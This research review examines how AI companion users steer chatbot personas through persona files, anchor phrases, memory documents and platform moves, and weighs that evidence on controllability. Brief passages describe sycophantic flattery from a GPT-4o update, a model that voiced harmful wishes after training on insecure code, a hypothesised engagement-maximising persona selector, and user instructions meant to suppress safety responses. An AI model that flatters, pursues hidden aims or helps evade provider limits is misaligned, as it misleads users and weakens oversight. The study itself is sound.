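# Folk Steering in AI Companion Communities as Evidence About Controllability

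## What are companion users trying to steer?

An AI companion is a chatbot persona with which a person keeps a continuing friendship or romance. The persona is the character the model presents, including its voice, values, manner and stated identity. Some people use dedicated apps such as Replika and Character.AI, and many others use general assistants such as ChatGPT. Companies change these models often, and a long conversation can shift a persona even when the model stays the same. People with companions therefore trade methods for getting a familiar character back, such as saved descriptions, repeated phrases and routines for opening a new chat. Folk steering means methods like these, which users rather than developers devise and share to make a model behave as they want. These methods bear on the question of how much a user's text can control a model, although the people who try them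 have no control group and know only one system very well.

In *Large Language Lovers*, Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026) interviewed a companion user, P11, whose ChatGPT companion had once produced a statement about being "wire-borne". P11 saved the text as the companion's account of itself, "in case I need to remind him". Nine of the thirteen interviewees, including P11, said that model changes had seriously affected their relationships. P11 eventually moved the companion to Grok, xAI's chatbot. Users who switched platforms generally copied over their memory logs and standing instructions. P11 reported that the companion said the same things on Grok as before, "maybe a little less poetic".

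*My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) quotes a member of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit forum for people with AI partners, who has turned the same idea into a set of steps. The user asks the companion to describe its own style in detail, saves the answer, and pastes it back in "whenever things drift". The member calls the saved text "voice DNA".

These users want at least two things back. They want the model to play the companion's role as before, with the same boundaries, values and style, and they want it to recall their shared history. *Best Friends, Not Forever* (Wu, 2026), an audit of companion chatbots in simulated conversations, scores the two separately, and a chatbot could do well on one and badly on the other. Many users also think of the companion as separate from the software. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) describes some participants who talk of carrying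 a companion's "essence" between platforms and others who regarded companion and platform as inseparable.

Users sometimes want a plainer manner rather than more warmth or romance. In *GPT-4o May 2025 Update wrongly forces unwanted “virtual companion mode”*, a complaint on OpenAI's forum, Mei objected that an update had pushed an assistant nicknamed Little Bucket into role-play, and asked OpenAI to remove the emotional closing phrases and the actions in parentheses. Mei wanted a particular earlier, plainer manner back.

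### The layers behind a persona

A user meets a companion as one character. Several layers of machinery produce it, and different people control them.

| Layer | Who can change it | What the user can see |
|---|---|---|
| Weights from pre-training | The developer | A new model name, if the developer gives it one |
| Post-training towards an assistant character | The developer | Changed behaviour, sometimes under the old name |
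| System prompt | The provider, or a company building on its model | Usually nothing; some providers publish theirs |
| Custom instructions | The user | The full text |
| Stored memories | The user and the service | The saved entries, if the user thinks to look |
| Current conversation | The user and the model, turn by turn | Every word, but not how much of it the model still takes in |
| Safety filters and routing | The provider | A refusal or a change of tone; the answering model's name only where the service displays it |

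A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Pre-training adjusts them so that the model predicts the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. Post-training adjusts them again on dialogues between a user and an assistant, reinforcing the answers the developer prefers. This second stage produces the default persona, the character a model shows when nobody asks for another. A developer can change that character without changing the product's name. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes a spring 2025 update that was meant to improve the model's default personality. The update made the replies so flattering that the company withdrew it, and the product kept the name GPT-4o throughout.

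The system prompt is text that the provider places ahead of every conversation, and it takes precedence over anything the user writes. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, point out that a provider can edit it in moments without retraining the model. Most providers keep the text confidential, but xAI posts Grok's prompts publicly, which shows how often it edits them. In one week of July 2025 it revised them several times and deleted, among other lines, one that had given Grok a dry sense of humour. Within months, Anthropic's published prompts for its chatbot Claude went from allowing some creative writing on sexual or violent themes to ruling out graphic versions. Either edit could change a companion overnight, and a user who did not follow the published prompts could not tell whether the prompt had been edited or the model retrained.

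Users have the most control over custom instructions, the standing text they write and the service adds to each conversation. They usually put a persona file there, which is a saved description of the companion's voice, history and traits. Neumann and colleagues explain that custom instructions rank below the developer's and provider's instructions, which users cannot see or change. A persona file may therefore fail because it describes the character badly, or because a higher-ranking instruction that the user has never read forbids the behaviour.

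Memories are harder to keep track of, since the service writes some of them itself. In *Your AI Is Still Obeying a Rule You Forgot*, Illingworth (2026) describes telling a research tool to fetch only peer-reviewed work and then forgetting the instruction, which filtered out useful papers for months without producing an error. The example doesn't involve a companion, but an outdated note about tone or boundaries could similarly affect a persona without the user noticing.

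The current conversation shapes the character too, often without the user intending it. In *How do your AI companions "come back" in new Chats?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one commenter argues that the user's own writing style brings the companion back in each new chat. This influence lasts only while the text stays within the context window, the amount of text a model can use when it writes a reply. FlowingData's *falling in love with a chatbot* (2025) quotes a New York Times account of a woman, Ayrin, whose ChatGPT companion, Leo, reached this limit after about a week, at roughly 30,000 words. The next Leo kept the outline of the relationship but lost the details, though nobody had updated anything. A blonde character in their stories became a brunette, and Leo became chaste until Ayrin coaxed the old manner back.

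Filters and routing come last in the chain. A filter blocks or alters certain content, and routing sends a message to a different model from the one the user selected. Either can remove a persona for a single reply without changing any other layer. *"Death" of a Chatbot* records users' frustration at such "out-of-character" answers and suggests that content safeguards may have triggered them. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that after users revolted against the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said ChatGPT would begin to show which model was answering.

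A few users control more of the software behind their companions. *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here’s what they said about their partners* (Tait, 2026) describes Rob, a software engineer and forum moderator whose companion runs on a platform he wrote and draws on several models at once. Rob controls the software around the models, but other people trained them. Most companion users work with custom instructions, memories and the conversation, and have to infer the rest of the system from how the companion talks.

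### One model, many characters

The best-developed explanation of why a page of description can change a chatbot's character is the persona selection model. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), written for Anthropic, sets out this explanation and credits the idea to several earlier writers. To predict how a novel or a forum thread continues, a language model needs some representation of what the people in it know, what they want and how they talk. Pre-training therefore leaves the model able to simulate a great many characters. Post-training favours one of them, the Assistant, and refines it. On this account, people who chat with an AI assistant are mostly dealing with that character.

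The theory predicts that if a developer trains a model to give a certain answer, the Assistant should become more like the sort of character who would answer that way. Marks and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers trained a model to insert security flaws into code without being asked, and the model then began to express a wish to harm people. This wider change did not occur when the researchers used similar examples in which the prompt asked for insecure code. The theory can explain this difference, since writing insecure code on request suggests an obliging character rather than a malicious one.

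Chen and colleagues (2025) located patterns in models' internal activity that correspond to traits such as sycophancy, and found that training data, system prompts and examples in the conversation could all strengthen or weaken these patterns. So a user's text can act on some of the same internal representations as a developer's training, though with less authority. Lu and colleagues (2025) found a direction in that activity, the "Assistant Axis", with the default assistant near one extreme. Emotional conversations were among those that moved models away from the default assistant. An intimate chat may therefore move a model away from its default persona before the user gives any instructions about character.

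Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how much the theory explains, and they describe a range of views. At one end is the "shoggoth" view, named after a monster in horror fiction, in which the underlying model has alien goals of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask. At the other end, the model is like an operating system that runs characters and has no goals of its own. In between, post-training might build a simple mechanism for choosing among characters. For instance, a model trained to maximise engagement might settle on whichever persona keeps a given user talking, even if no persona has that aim. This middle case is the awkward one for companion users, because a character who seemed to emerge naturally might owe its form to such a mechanism.

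The evidence does not settle whether characters account for most of a model's behaviour. Marks and colleagues warn that the representations a model keeps from pre-training may be the easiest for researchers to find, which would make the evidence for the theory look stronger than it is. They also expect that much heavier post-training could make models less persona-like. If characters do account for most of the behaviour, a description that identifies the right character should bring back something close to it, even on a retrained model. Where post-training has added other mechanisms, such as a learned block on sexual content, a better description may not help.

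### Steerability, controllability and two kinds of change

Steerability is how far a user's text can move a model's behaviour towards a chosen target. It is a property of the model and its surrounding system. Lee and colleagues use the term "steering strategies" for the explicit actions people take on a platform to create, maintain or recover a companion. Results can depend on both the user's skill and the model's steerability, so a success story on a forum does not by itself show which was responsible.

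Controllability is the wider property, and it comes down to three questions:

- Can the user's text produce the behaviour at all?
- Does the behaviour last, through a long conversation, a new chat or a change of model?
- Do the provider's limits hold meanwhile?

An attempt to steer a companion can succeed in one respect and fail in another. A pasted description might restore the companion's voice at once but stop working fifty messages later. Or it might restore the voice permanently but also restore a kind of talk that the provider has tried to stop. A user may count that second result as a complete success, while an auditor checking the provider's safeguards would count it as a failure.

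The second question also depends on whether the persona has to persist through persona drift or a model update. Persona drift is gradual movement away from an assigned or default persona while the model itself stays the same. A model update is a provider's change to the model or the system around it, including an unannounced edit to the system prompt. Wu uses "behavioral drift" for gradual or recurrent erosion and "persona collapse" for outright loss of the role. Both terms describe what an observer sees, whatever the cause.

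Users can rarely tell drift from an update. One member of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI wrote that a companion called Azrael "feels kinda...different?" after time away. Pataranutaporn and colleagues class the post as drift within a stable model version, but the quoted words would also fit an unannounced edit, a new entry in memory, or a fresh chat that lacked the old context, as with Ayrin's Leo. A report like this is good evidence that something in the replies seemed wrong to a close observer, but much weaker evidence about which part of the system changed.

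### Who the communities are

r/MyBoyfriendIsAI opened in December 2024 and supplies much of the research. Pataranutaporn and colleagues, whose data run to August 2025, gave its membership as more than 27,000. Lee and colleagues, who collected theirs between October and December of that year, put it at over 75,000. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and the outcry over the change brought the forum to public notice, as The Guardian's *AI lovers grieve loss of ChatGPT’s old model* (2025) reported. Membership counts on Reddit include onlookers, so the number of people who keep a companion is probably smaller.

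Its members mostly talk about general assistants. In the 1,506 top-ranked posts that Pataranutaporn and colleagues analysed, 36.7% mentioned a relationship with ChatGPT or another OpenAI system, compared with 2.6% for Character.AI and 1.6% for Replika. A language model classified the posts. Replika's users also have their own forum, so the figures describe this community rather than companion users in general. How users steer depends on the platform. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026) describes how Character.AI users write a short persona definition, supply sample dialogue and edit the chatbot's replies directly. On a general assistant, people build something similar from custom instructions, memories and saved files.

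Other English-language groups gather on Discord and in smaller Reddit forums, and romance is only part of what they discuss. Fabes (2026), in *Me and My Bot*, examined 5,504 posts from eight companion communities and found that 45% concerned the writer's own relationship, although the search terms favoured relationship talk. Chang, Huh-Yoo and Razi (2026), in *Technically Love*, studied posts by people with romantic companions from 2017 to 2025 and found that discussion shifted from intimacy towards technical problems and platforms' conduct. r/MyBoyfriendIsAI bans debate about whether AI is conscious, so researchers who read the forum miss some of what members believe about their companions.

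The practice extends beyond English. *Your 5 is Not My 4o* (Lin, 2025) found users of the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu mourning GPT-4o in much the same terms as those on Reddit and X. On 15 July 2026, rules on humanlike AI services took effect in China, and at least two major platforms removed the companions that users had built. *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* ("My AI lover disappeared this summer"), a 2026 news feature from 凤凰网, describes people exporting chat logs of more than a million characters and loading them into programs on their own computers. Others refused to try because they believed a companion moved this way would no longer be the same one.

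## Which changes made users start steering?

A user may use a saved description whenever a companion seems off, but the big waves of complaint followed decisions by companies and regulators. Many of those decisions have a public date, so observers can treat them as natural experiments and compare what happened before and after. The comparisons are rough because a company can change several layers at once and need not say which. The responses that Lee and colleagues recorded included new instructions and a move to another platform, and whether either could work depended on what the company had changed.

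### Thirty disruptions

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compiles 30 events from February 2023 to May 2026 in which a platform altered or ended people's relationships with an AI companion. It covers 19 platforms, three of them general assistants, and sorts the events by what changed for the user.

| Type of disruption | Events | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal of a companion, model or whole service | 11 | The companion app Soulmate closed |
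| Limits on how much users can chat or keep | 7 | The app Chai cut visible chat history to 14 days |
| Limits on what a conversation may include | 5 | Character.AI restricted romantic talk for teenagers |
| Change of underlying model | 4 | Character.AI introduced a model called PipSqueak 2 |
| Loss of one way to reach the service | 2 | SpicyChat's iPhone app left the App Store |
| Removal of a feature | 1 | Replika dropped erotic role-play |

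Safety or regulation prompted 15 of the events, commercial reasons prompted 11 and product development prompted five, with one event counted twice. The same cause could lead to different types of change. For example, pressure over safety led Replika to remove a feature and Character.AI to limit how long teenagers could chat.

Do and colleagues included an event only if a companion or service had disappeared or if they found documented complaints. The list therefore leaves out model changes that nobody minded, so it does not show how often a companion survives an update. All four model changes on the list upset people, and the search for such changes was not exhaustive.

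For 19 of the events, the researchers also measured the reaction on Reddit, using 7.1 million posts and comments from 90 days before each change to 14 days after. Their statistical model estimates the earlier trend in each platform's forums and tests for a jump on the day of the change and a different slope afterwards. It uses three unrelated forums to account for wider shifts in mood. Expressions of anxiety, stress and suicidal thoughts jumped, as did the emotional intensity of grief-related language.

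Several of these jumps were larger when the change removed or sharply restricted something that had sustained the relationship. Do and colleagues call this "relational discontinuity", which they coded from the facts of the change, without looking at the reaction. They rated GPT-4o's removal as high. They rated the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flattering as low, because users could still talk to the model they had chosen.

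In 22 of the 30 events, the platform gave no practical help with the transition, and some reactions were also worse in those events. Practical help includes chat exports and continued access to an older model, both of which are useful for folk steering. The Reddit results need some caution. Most of the scores come from automated classifiers trained on forums such as r/depression, and these classifiers measure language; they do not diagnose anyone. A disruption can also draw in new posters, so part of a jump in scores may reflect a change in who was writing.

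### Replika removes one behaviour

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content on the app. Luka, Replika's parent company, then removed erotic role-play for users everywhere. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) describes how companions that had previously joined in sexual role-play began replying "let's change the subject".

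A stock reply to one kind of message suggests that Luka had added a filter or a similar rule. It may have changed other things too, because users on the free plan also complained that their companions' personalities had changed, even though only subscribers had been able to use erotic role-play. Luka may also have adjusted its filters several times afterwards.

Subscribers could still choose a relationship status, such as friend or spouse, and users could buy changes to a companion's personality traits. Lange (2026) points out in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* that users could not reverse Luka's change from within the conversation. Many complained on Reddit and Discord instead. On 24 March, Luka let people who had signed up before 1 February return to their earlier version, with erotic role-play restored.

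De Freitas and colleagues analysed 12,793 posts by 3,784 people in Replika forums in January and February 2023. After the change, the average number of positive posts a day rose from about 24 to 60, and the average number of negative posts rose from about 23 to 141. The negative share rose by about 11 percentage points. It barely moved across the same dates in 2022 and fell slightly after a different Replika update in June 2023, so a seasonal swing or a general dislike of updates probably doesn't explain the rise. The researchers classified posts by emotion rather than technique, so these figures do not show how many people tried to get around the block, or whether anyone managed it.

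The same paper helps explain why people would put effort into repair. In one survey, 101 users recruited from Replika forums rated their relationship with their Replika as closer and more satisfying than their relationship with a close friend, but less so than with a close family member. In a second survey, 120 users expected to mourn a Replika more than a favourite app, car or game character, but less than a pet. People who post in fan forums are probably more attached than the average user.

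### GPT-4o goes, returns and goes again

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model. GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days, and most users lost access to it immediately. The change replaced the model's weights, the part of the system that users can do least about. Users still had their custom instructions, memories and old chats, so they could give GPT-5 the text that had shaped their companion on GPT-4o.

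Within days of the protests, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option. Users who had kept the same instructions throughout could then compare how GPT-4o, GPT-5, and the restored GPT-4o responded to them. If the familiar manner disappeared with GPT-4o and returned with it, much of that manner probably came from the model's weights rather than the instructions. The comparison became less reliable in September, when OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT might route sensitive or emotional messages to another model.

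The reversal also gave users reason to think they might recover a lost companion. *[Paper] What Happens When an AI Companion “Dies”?*, a post on OpenAI's forum, summarises MIT Media Lab research on how people interpret such losses. Users who believed a loss was reversible could get stuck trying to restore the old personality, for example from archived chats.

OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and did so on 13 February. The company said it had built GPT-4o's warmth into its newer models. Semafor's *Chatbot lovers foreshadow AI's new normal* cites four people with AI companions who said the newer models communicated differently. Four interviews cannot establish how different the models were, but they show that a provider's attempt to reproduce a model's manner can fail to convince attentive users.

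Such judgments are now difficult to check against the original. Yiwen Wu's *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) traces which versions OpenAI kept available through its API, the interface that lets other software use a model. In March 2025, OpenAI said the updated GPT-4o then running in ChatGPT was available through the API as chatgpt-4o-latest. It planned to bring the improvements to a dated snapshot, a version that stays fixed, but Wu found no snapshot matching the later model. OpenAI removed chatgpt-4o-latest on 17 February 2026, and the newest snapshot dates from November 2024.

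Researchers therefore cannot run a user's persona file on the version of GPT-4o that many people used in the summer of 2025. They can run it on the November 2024 snapshot, but any mismatch might come from the updates in between. Saved conversations allow some comparison of style, but nobody can ask the missing version new questions or repeat an old one to see how much its answers varied.

### What the #keep4o posts asked for

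People who wanted GPT-4o back campaigned on X under the hashtag #keep4o, and two researchers have analysed their posts. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) covers 1,482 English-language posts from 6 to 14 August 2025, written by only 381 accounts. Two coders read every post and applied ten categories. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion or something similar, and 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. These groups overlap, and 59% of the posts fitted none of the ten categories.

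Some people who depended on GPT-4o for work had learned its quirks and built prompting strategies around them. Their steering skill was partly knowledge of that one model, and they complained that the replacement had undone their effort. Companion users may have lost something similar. Someone who has spent a year learning which phrases bring out a certain tone may find that the next model responds to them differently.

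Lai argues that taking away users' choice turned private grievances into a protest about rights. To test this, Lai searched the posts for language about lost choice and checked whether those posts also used language about rights or grief. Lai treats the results as associations because all of this language came from the same posts. Someone who complains about losing a choice is also likely to talk about rights, whatever started the complaint.

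Wu's corpus is much larger, with 61,846 original posts written in 38 languages by 6,270 accounts from August 2025 to March 2026. Posting peaked around the February retirement. GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, sorted the posts into categories that Wu had defined. Of the 57,419 posts clear enough to classify, 22,879 gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing changes to it. Of these, 37% cited trust or the continuity of a relationship, 31% cited the model's style or the quality of its replies, and 28% argued that no equivalent alternative existed. A post could count towards two reasons.

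Only 2.3% of the classifiable posts were mainly about alternatives or ways to move elsewhere. This share may understate how common it was to steer or port companions, because a campaign hashtag attracts people who want the model back, and Wu excluded replies, where practical tips may be more common. Among the 27,560 posts that made an explicit demand, 42% asked OpenAI to restore or keep access, and 21% objected to interventions in the model's behaviour, such as routing. Fewer than 4% asked for long-term preservation or independent use, for example through fixed snapshots or open weights, although a later test would need a fixed snapshot.

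The coding is still provisional. Wu compared how five AI models and one human coder labeled the reasons in a sample of 200 posts, and found moderate to substantial agreement on the main categories. Wu has not yet checked the labels for themes and demands in the same way, so the 2.3% figure is less certain than the figures for reasons.

A newer study by De Freitas and colleagues compares the ChatGPT and Replika episodes. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that the team analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each update. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% in the Replika forums and from 20% to 33% in the ChatGPT forums. Users in both wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Among posts expressing this kind of loss, about 20% in the Replika forums and 15% in the ChatGPT forums also mentioned mental health.

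The larger shift at Replika fits its focus on intimate relationships, but other differences could have contributed. Luka blocked one behaviour without warning, whereas OpenAI advertised GPT-5 in advance and replaced the whole model. Many people in the ChatGPT forums also had no companion to lose. Two events are too few to separate these explanations, but they do show that blocking a behaviour or changing the model could make users feel they were talking to someone else.

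### Character.AI and the companions removed in China

Character.AI's users have faced changes to several parts of the system. Lange describes how the company tightened its content filters in 2023 and 2024, after which familiar characters became evasive, broke character or refused topics they had previously discussed. Lange uses the case to illustrate a philosophical argument and does not say how many characters changed. Users could still rewrite a character's definition and edit its replies, but the company controlled the filters.

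The later move to PipSqueak 2 changed the underlying model. Do and colleagues report that people in the company's feedback thread found characters repetitive, less conversational and inconsistent with their earlier personalities, and that many preferred older models. To a user, these changes could look much like the effects of a tighter filter, but a better character definition is more likely to help with a new model than with a blocked topic.

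The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 to sell itself under court supervision. *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) told users that the platform would close if no suitable buyer came forward, and reminded them that they could export their data. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the platform and its AI models with a bid of over $32 million. Disney won a licence to some of the intellectual property, along with certain legal claims, for $20 million.

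The sale still needs the court's approval. The company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) listed the hearing for 3 and 4 December, but it has since moved to 7 and 8 December. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general tried to block the sale over children's private conversations on the platform. The company now says that the accounts of users under 18 will not transfer. Adults are supposed to keep their accounts, characters and chat histories when the deal closes, around 31 December.

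If the sale goes through, the new owner will control the models, filters and system prompts behind characters that users wrote. The announcement includes no commitment to keep these unchanged. Because the date of the handover is known in advance, which is rare for such changes, someone could ask a character a fixed set of questions now and repeat them afterward.

Some Chinese platforms removed companions entirely after the July 2026 rules took effect, whereas Replika users had lost only one kind of conversation after the Italian order three years earlier. Users of these Chinese platforms couldn't restore their companions by rewriting instructions there. Anyone who reloaded exported chat logs at home had to use a different model.

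### What each kind of change reveals about control

Lange argues that a provider can define, revise and withdraw the space in which a companion operates, while users can only shape the companion within that space. The Replika and GPT-4o reversals fit this account. In both cases, the old option returned because users' outcry persuaded the company to restore it, not because users steered the model.

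The argument doesn't settle how much users can steer a model within the limits a provider sets. The evidence on this depends on the kind of change users are responding to. After a policy change, such as Replika's, the model may still be capable of the missing behaviour. If new wording brings the behaviour back, the provider's limit has failed. If it doesn't, the user learns that the limit held against that attempt, but little about how well the model would play the character if allowed to.

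Once an app shuts down, users can no longer reach its model, so nothing they write afterwards can show how steerable it was. Soulmate gave about a week's notice before it closed. Banks's study of 58 Soulmate users, as summarised by Do and colleagues, found that many tried to recreate their companion on another platform. A successful copy would show that the new model could follow the user's description, but not that the description had shaped the companion on Soulmate, where the app's own model and settings might have supplied most of the character.

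A change of model comes closest to a test of steerability, because the user's text can stay the same while the weights change. If a persona file produces much the same character on GPT-5 as on GPT-4o, the file probably determines much of that character. If the character changes, the old model must have supplied something the file left out, unless the provider also changed the system prompt or filters. Users seldom make this comparison cleanly, because they start rewriting the file as soon as the replies feel wrong.

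Users also need good examples of the model's behaviour from before the change. In August 2025, people who had saved nothing could only search their old chats until GPT-4o came back. They had two weeks' notice before the final retirement, long enough to save the model's answers to questions they could later ask a replacement.

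## What do users do to keep or restore a companion?

When a companion's manner changes, users correct its replies, repeat familiar phrases, rewrite its instructions or reload records of the relationship. If that fails, some switch to another model or leave the service. Most of what researchers know about these methods comes from two studies that drew heavily on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI. Both record what users say they do, without testing the methods.

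### Two studies of one community

Pataranutaporn and colleagues used software to group the 1,506 posts they studied into six themes by meaning, and to divide most of the themes into sub-themes. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, named the groups, and the researchers checked its interpretations.

The paper gives each sub-theme as a percentage of its theme, not of all posts. Preservation strategies and rituals made up 22.22% of the theme on coping with model updates and loss. That theme held 16.73% of all posts, or about 252, so preservation strategies and rituals accounted for about 56 posts, less than 4% of the sample. The paper also gives 22.22% for posts about drift within a stable model version, but that figure is hard to interpret because the theme's five sub-themes already add up to 100% without drift.

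Much of the practical advice falls under another theme, on relationships with ChatGPT. That theme contains about 276 posts, including roughly 87 on giving the companion feedback, 75 on guidance and moving between platforms, and 69 on personalisation. The 56 posts are only the popular posts that the software put in one group, so their number is a poor guide to how many members try to preserve a companion.

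Lee and colleagues collected 2,464 Reddit posts and 39,403 comments. They also ran a survey for people who had been in a close relationship with a chatbot for at least two months, and kept 43 of the 502 responses after removing spam and low-quality answers. They interviewed 13 people for 60 to 80 minutes each.

They sort steering by its purpose:

- **Creating** a companion includes writing instructions, but also mirroring, in which the companion picks up the user's interests and manner without being told to.
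- **Maintaining** one involves keeping records, setting boundaries and learning how the technology works.
- **Recovering** one involves anchor phrases, instructions meant to prevent safety responses, and moves to other services.

One tool can serve all of these purposes. Custom instructions may start as a character sketch, then gain rules about boundaries, and later include lines meant to prevent a safety response. Sorting the methods by layer rather than by purpose makes it easier to see why one might work. The explanations below come from people in these two studies and from *User-Driven Value Alignment* (2024), which studied how users respond when companions make biased or discriminatory remarks.

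| Practice | Layer it acts on | How users explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting and praising replies | Current conversation, and memories if the service saves the correction | The companion learns from consistent feedback |
| Repeating an anchor phrase | Current conversation | Familiar words re-establish continuity |
| Keeping a daily ritual | Current conversation | Continuity lives in what the pair do every day |
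| Retelling shared history | Current conversation | Each retelling deepens the bond |
| Writing custom instructions | Custom instructions | A fixed description keeps the voice intact |
| Keeping and pruning memory documents | Stored memories, plus files outside the service | The record preserves the companion's essence |
| Restarting a chat | Current conversation | Earlier messages may still influence the replies |
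| Choosing another model on the same service | Weights and post-training | Some models have more humour and spontaneity |
| Moving to another service | Every layer the old provider controlled | The companion is separate from the platform |

### Correction, retelling and ritual

The simplest method is to tell the companion what was wrong with a reply. One member quoted by Pataranutaporn and colleagues advises others to object whenever the companion drifts and to praise it when it sounds right, and writes that with enough repetition "it learns". The sample corrections include telling the companion that a reply was "too sterile" or that it "sounded like a default bot".

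Correcting a companion can change its later replies, because the correction stays in the conversation and the service may also save it as a memory. But it does not retrain the model as the user types, so someone who spends weeks correcting a companion in one chat could lose much of the benefit when they open another.

The users in *User-Driven Value Alignment* wanted a companion to stop saying something offensive, which is a clearer target than a familiar voice. They found that regenerating or rewriting a reply removed it, but similar remarks could come back. They generally thought patient argument might work better in the long term. One participant instead added lines about politeness and respect for women to the character's settings, and saw fewer such remarks. Another warned that previous conversations might still affect the companion's language. These are impressions, but it makes sense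 that editing the settings would help, because a setting can apply to every chat, while an argument is part of only one.

Users also try to bring back a shared past. In one of the preservation posts, a user credits a "tacita ritual", apparently a daily cup of tea, with carrying the relationship from GPT-4o to GPT-5 while others "felt a cold reset". The user advises people to keep logs or PDFs of important conversations and to build a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT with its own instructions. The user also suggests inventing a small daily ritual and retelling the couple's story, saying that each retelling "strengthens intimacy".

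Retelling also puts the history back in the context window, where the model can use it. A ritual might do the same if the user repeats enough of the old wording. It might also put the user in a familiar mood, so that they write the way they used to, and the model may then respond to that style.

Anchor phrases are a shorter version of the same idea. One survey respondent described "repeating specific phrases, dynamics, or shared emotional cues" after an update. Lee and colleagues say that most of their thirteen interviewees used anchor words. They list seven who did, but one of the labels, P14, doesn't match any interviewee. They suggest that the words tie the personality to a stable pattern inside the model, but their interviews could not test this. P13 also tried to get the word "sunflower" into Claude's training data as an anchor. Lee and colleagues do not report whether this had any effect.

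### Instructions and memory documents

Some interviewees wrote custom instructions to create the character they wanted. P2 and P10 developed theirs with the companion. Instructions developed this way usually came after a personality had emerged in conversation. P4's companion wrote the instructions itself.

Instructions that users write after a companion has started behaving a certain way partly describe what the model was already doing, which matters for anyone using these accounts as evidence of control. If the companion keeps behaving that way, the instructions may be steering it, or it might have behaved much the same without them. A user would learn more by removing the instructions for a few chats, though someone fond of the companion might understandably not want to.

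Some users want their companion's behaviour to vary. One member of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI designed a document listing the companion's mood, health, hunger, sleep and recent reading. The user planned to have the companion generate a random number for each item before a chat, to produce a variation on "her base personality". An auditor who measured success by day-to-day consistency would give this companion a lower score, even though its user wanted the variation.

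Memory documents take more upkeep. Lee and colleagues found that people recorded milestones, past discussions and facts about both partners, and kept these records on the chatbot's platform and in outside programs such as Google Docs and Obsidian, a note-taking app. Several users pruned the records regularly because the service had limited space and old entries went out of date. They often had the AI help, and participants P4, P9 and P11 described the companion as the main organiser.

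Having the model write the summaries saves work, but it also means the model selects what is kept. A summary that exaggerates a trait or omits a disagreement can be loaded into later chats as established history. After a few rounds, the companion could drift from the original even if the user faithfully reloaded every document. The interviews don't show how often this happens, and checking would require comparing the summaries with the original conversations.

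Survey respondents used instructions and direct requests more than most other methods, and were more reluctant to edit a companion's memories or conversation history. Some participants in the study avoided direct control out of respect for what they saw as the companion's agency. P4 and P7, for example, asked their companions to choose their own names. This respect might explain some of the reluctance to edit memories, but the survey did not establish the reason.

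### Restarting and moving

Starting a new chat clears the current conversation but normally keeps the custom instructions and saved memories. This makes sense when something in the conversation has made the companion act out of character, but it can do harm when the character depended on that conversation. One member of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI described a glitch that deleted almost all of a deep conversation with a companion called Lior. Afterwards Lior had "no memory left", so whatever the service had stored elsewhere was evidently not enough for this user.

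When a new chat doesn't help, users can change the model. In the survey by Lee and colleagues, changing models within a service was more common than leaving it. Interviewees who left ChatGPT went to Claude, Grok, Gemini and Mistral's Le Chat, and P7 tried running models locally. P10 accepted in advance that the companion "would be a little bit different".

Users judge a move by more than whether the instructions and memories transferred. *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026) studied people in China whose companions were disrupted as new AI rules came in. Shared history mattered to them when the companion could use it in conversation, for instance to resume something the two had left unfinished. They also wanted their interactions to feel familiar, which depended partly on the new model and on features such as voice and unprompted messages. Some said the companion was "still him", while others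 called it "a copy" or "a stranger". A companion could seem like someone else to its user even if it kept its records and familiar features.

### Who steers, and when

Lee and colleagues asked survey respondents how open they were to steering and which methods they used, then had software sort the answers into three groups:

- **High openness:** these people steer directly. P12, for example, asked a companion explicitly for specific behaviours.
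- **Mixed openness:** they prefer indirect methods and moving. P10 readily took a companion to other models when safety limits got in the way.
- **Low openness:** they do little deliberate steering. P1 encouraged a companion to define his own identity and hesitated to control him.

The researchers warn that these types may not hold for other companion users, because the sample was small and the groupings varied between runs. Participants also don't always fit their type. P1, the example of low openness, moved a companion from ChatGPT to Claude, which changes more of the system than any custom instruction does.

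Overall, survey respondents leaned against steering, and many were happy for a companion's character to emerge and change over time. This makes their success stories harder to interpret, because a user with a loose idea of who the companion should be will accept a wider range of replies as coming from the same person. P12's specific requests give a model more ways to fail, so a success there is stronger evidence of steerability.

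Respondents said they steered more after a model update that harmed the relationship, and also after joining a companion community, probably because a bad update gives people a reason to steer and a community gives them the methods. The two events can coincide, though. Pataranutaporn and colleagues quote someone who discovered r/MyBoyfriendIsAI through a hostile post during the GPT-5 launch. Such a person might have steered more that month without reading any advice. The survey also relied on people's memory of whether their use of these methods had risen, fallen or stayed the same.

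### How the methods spread

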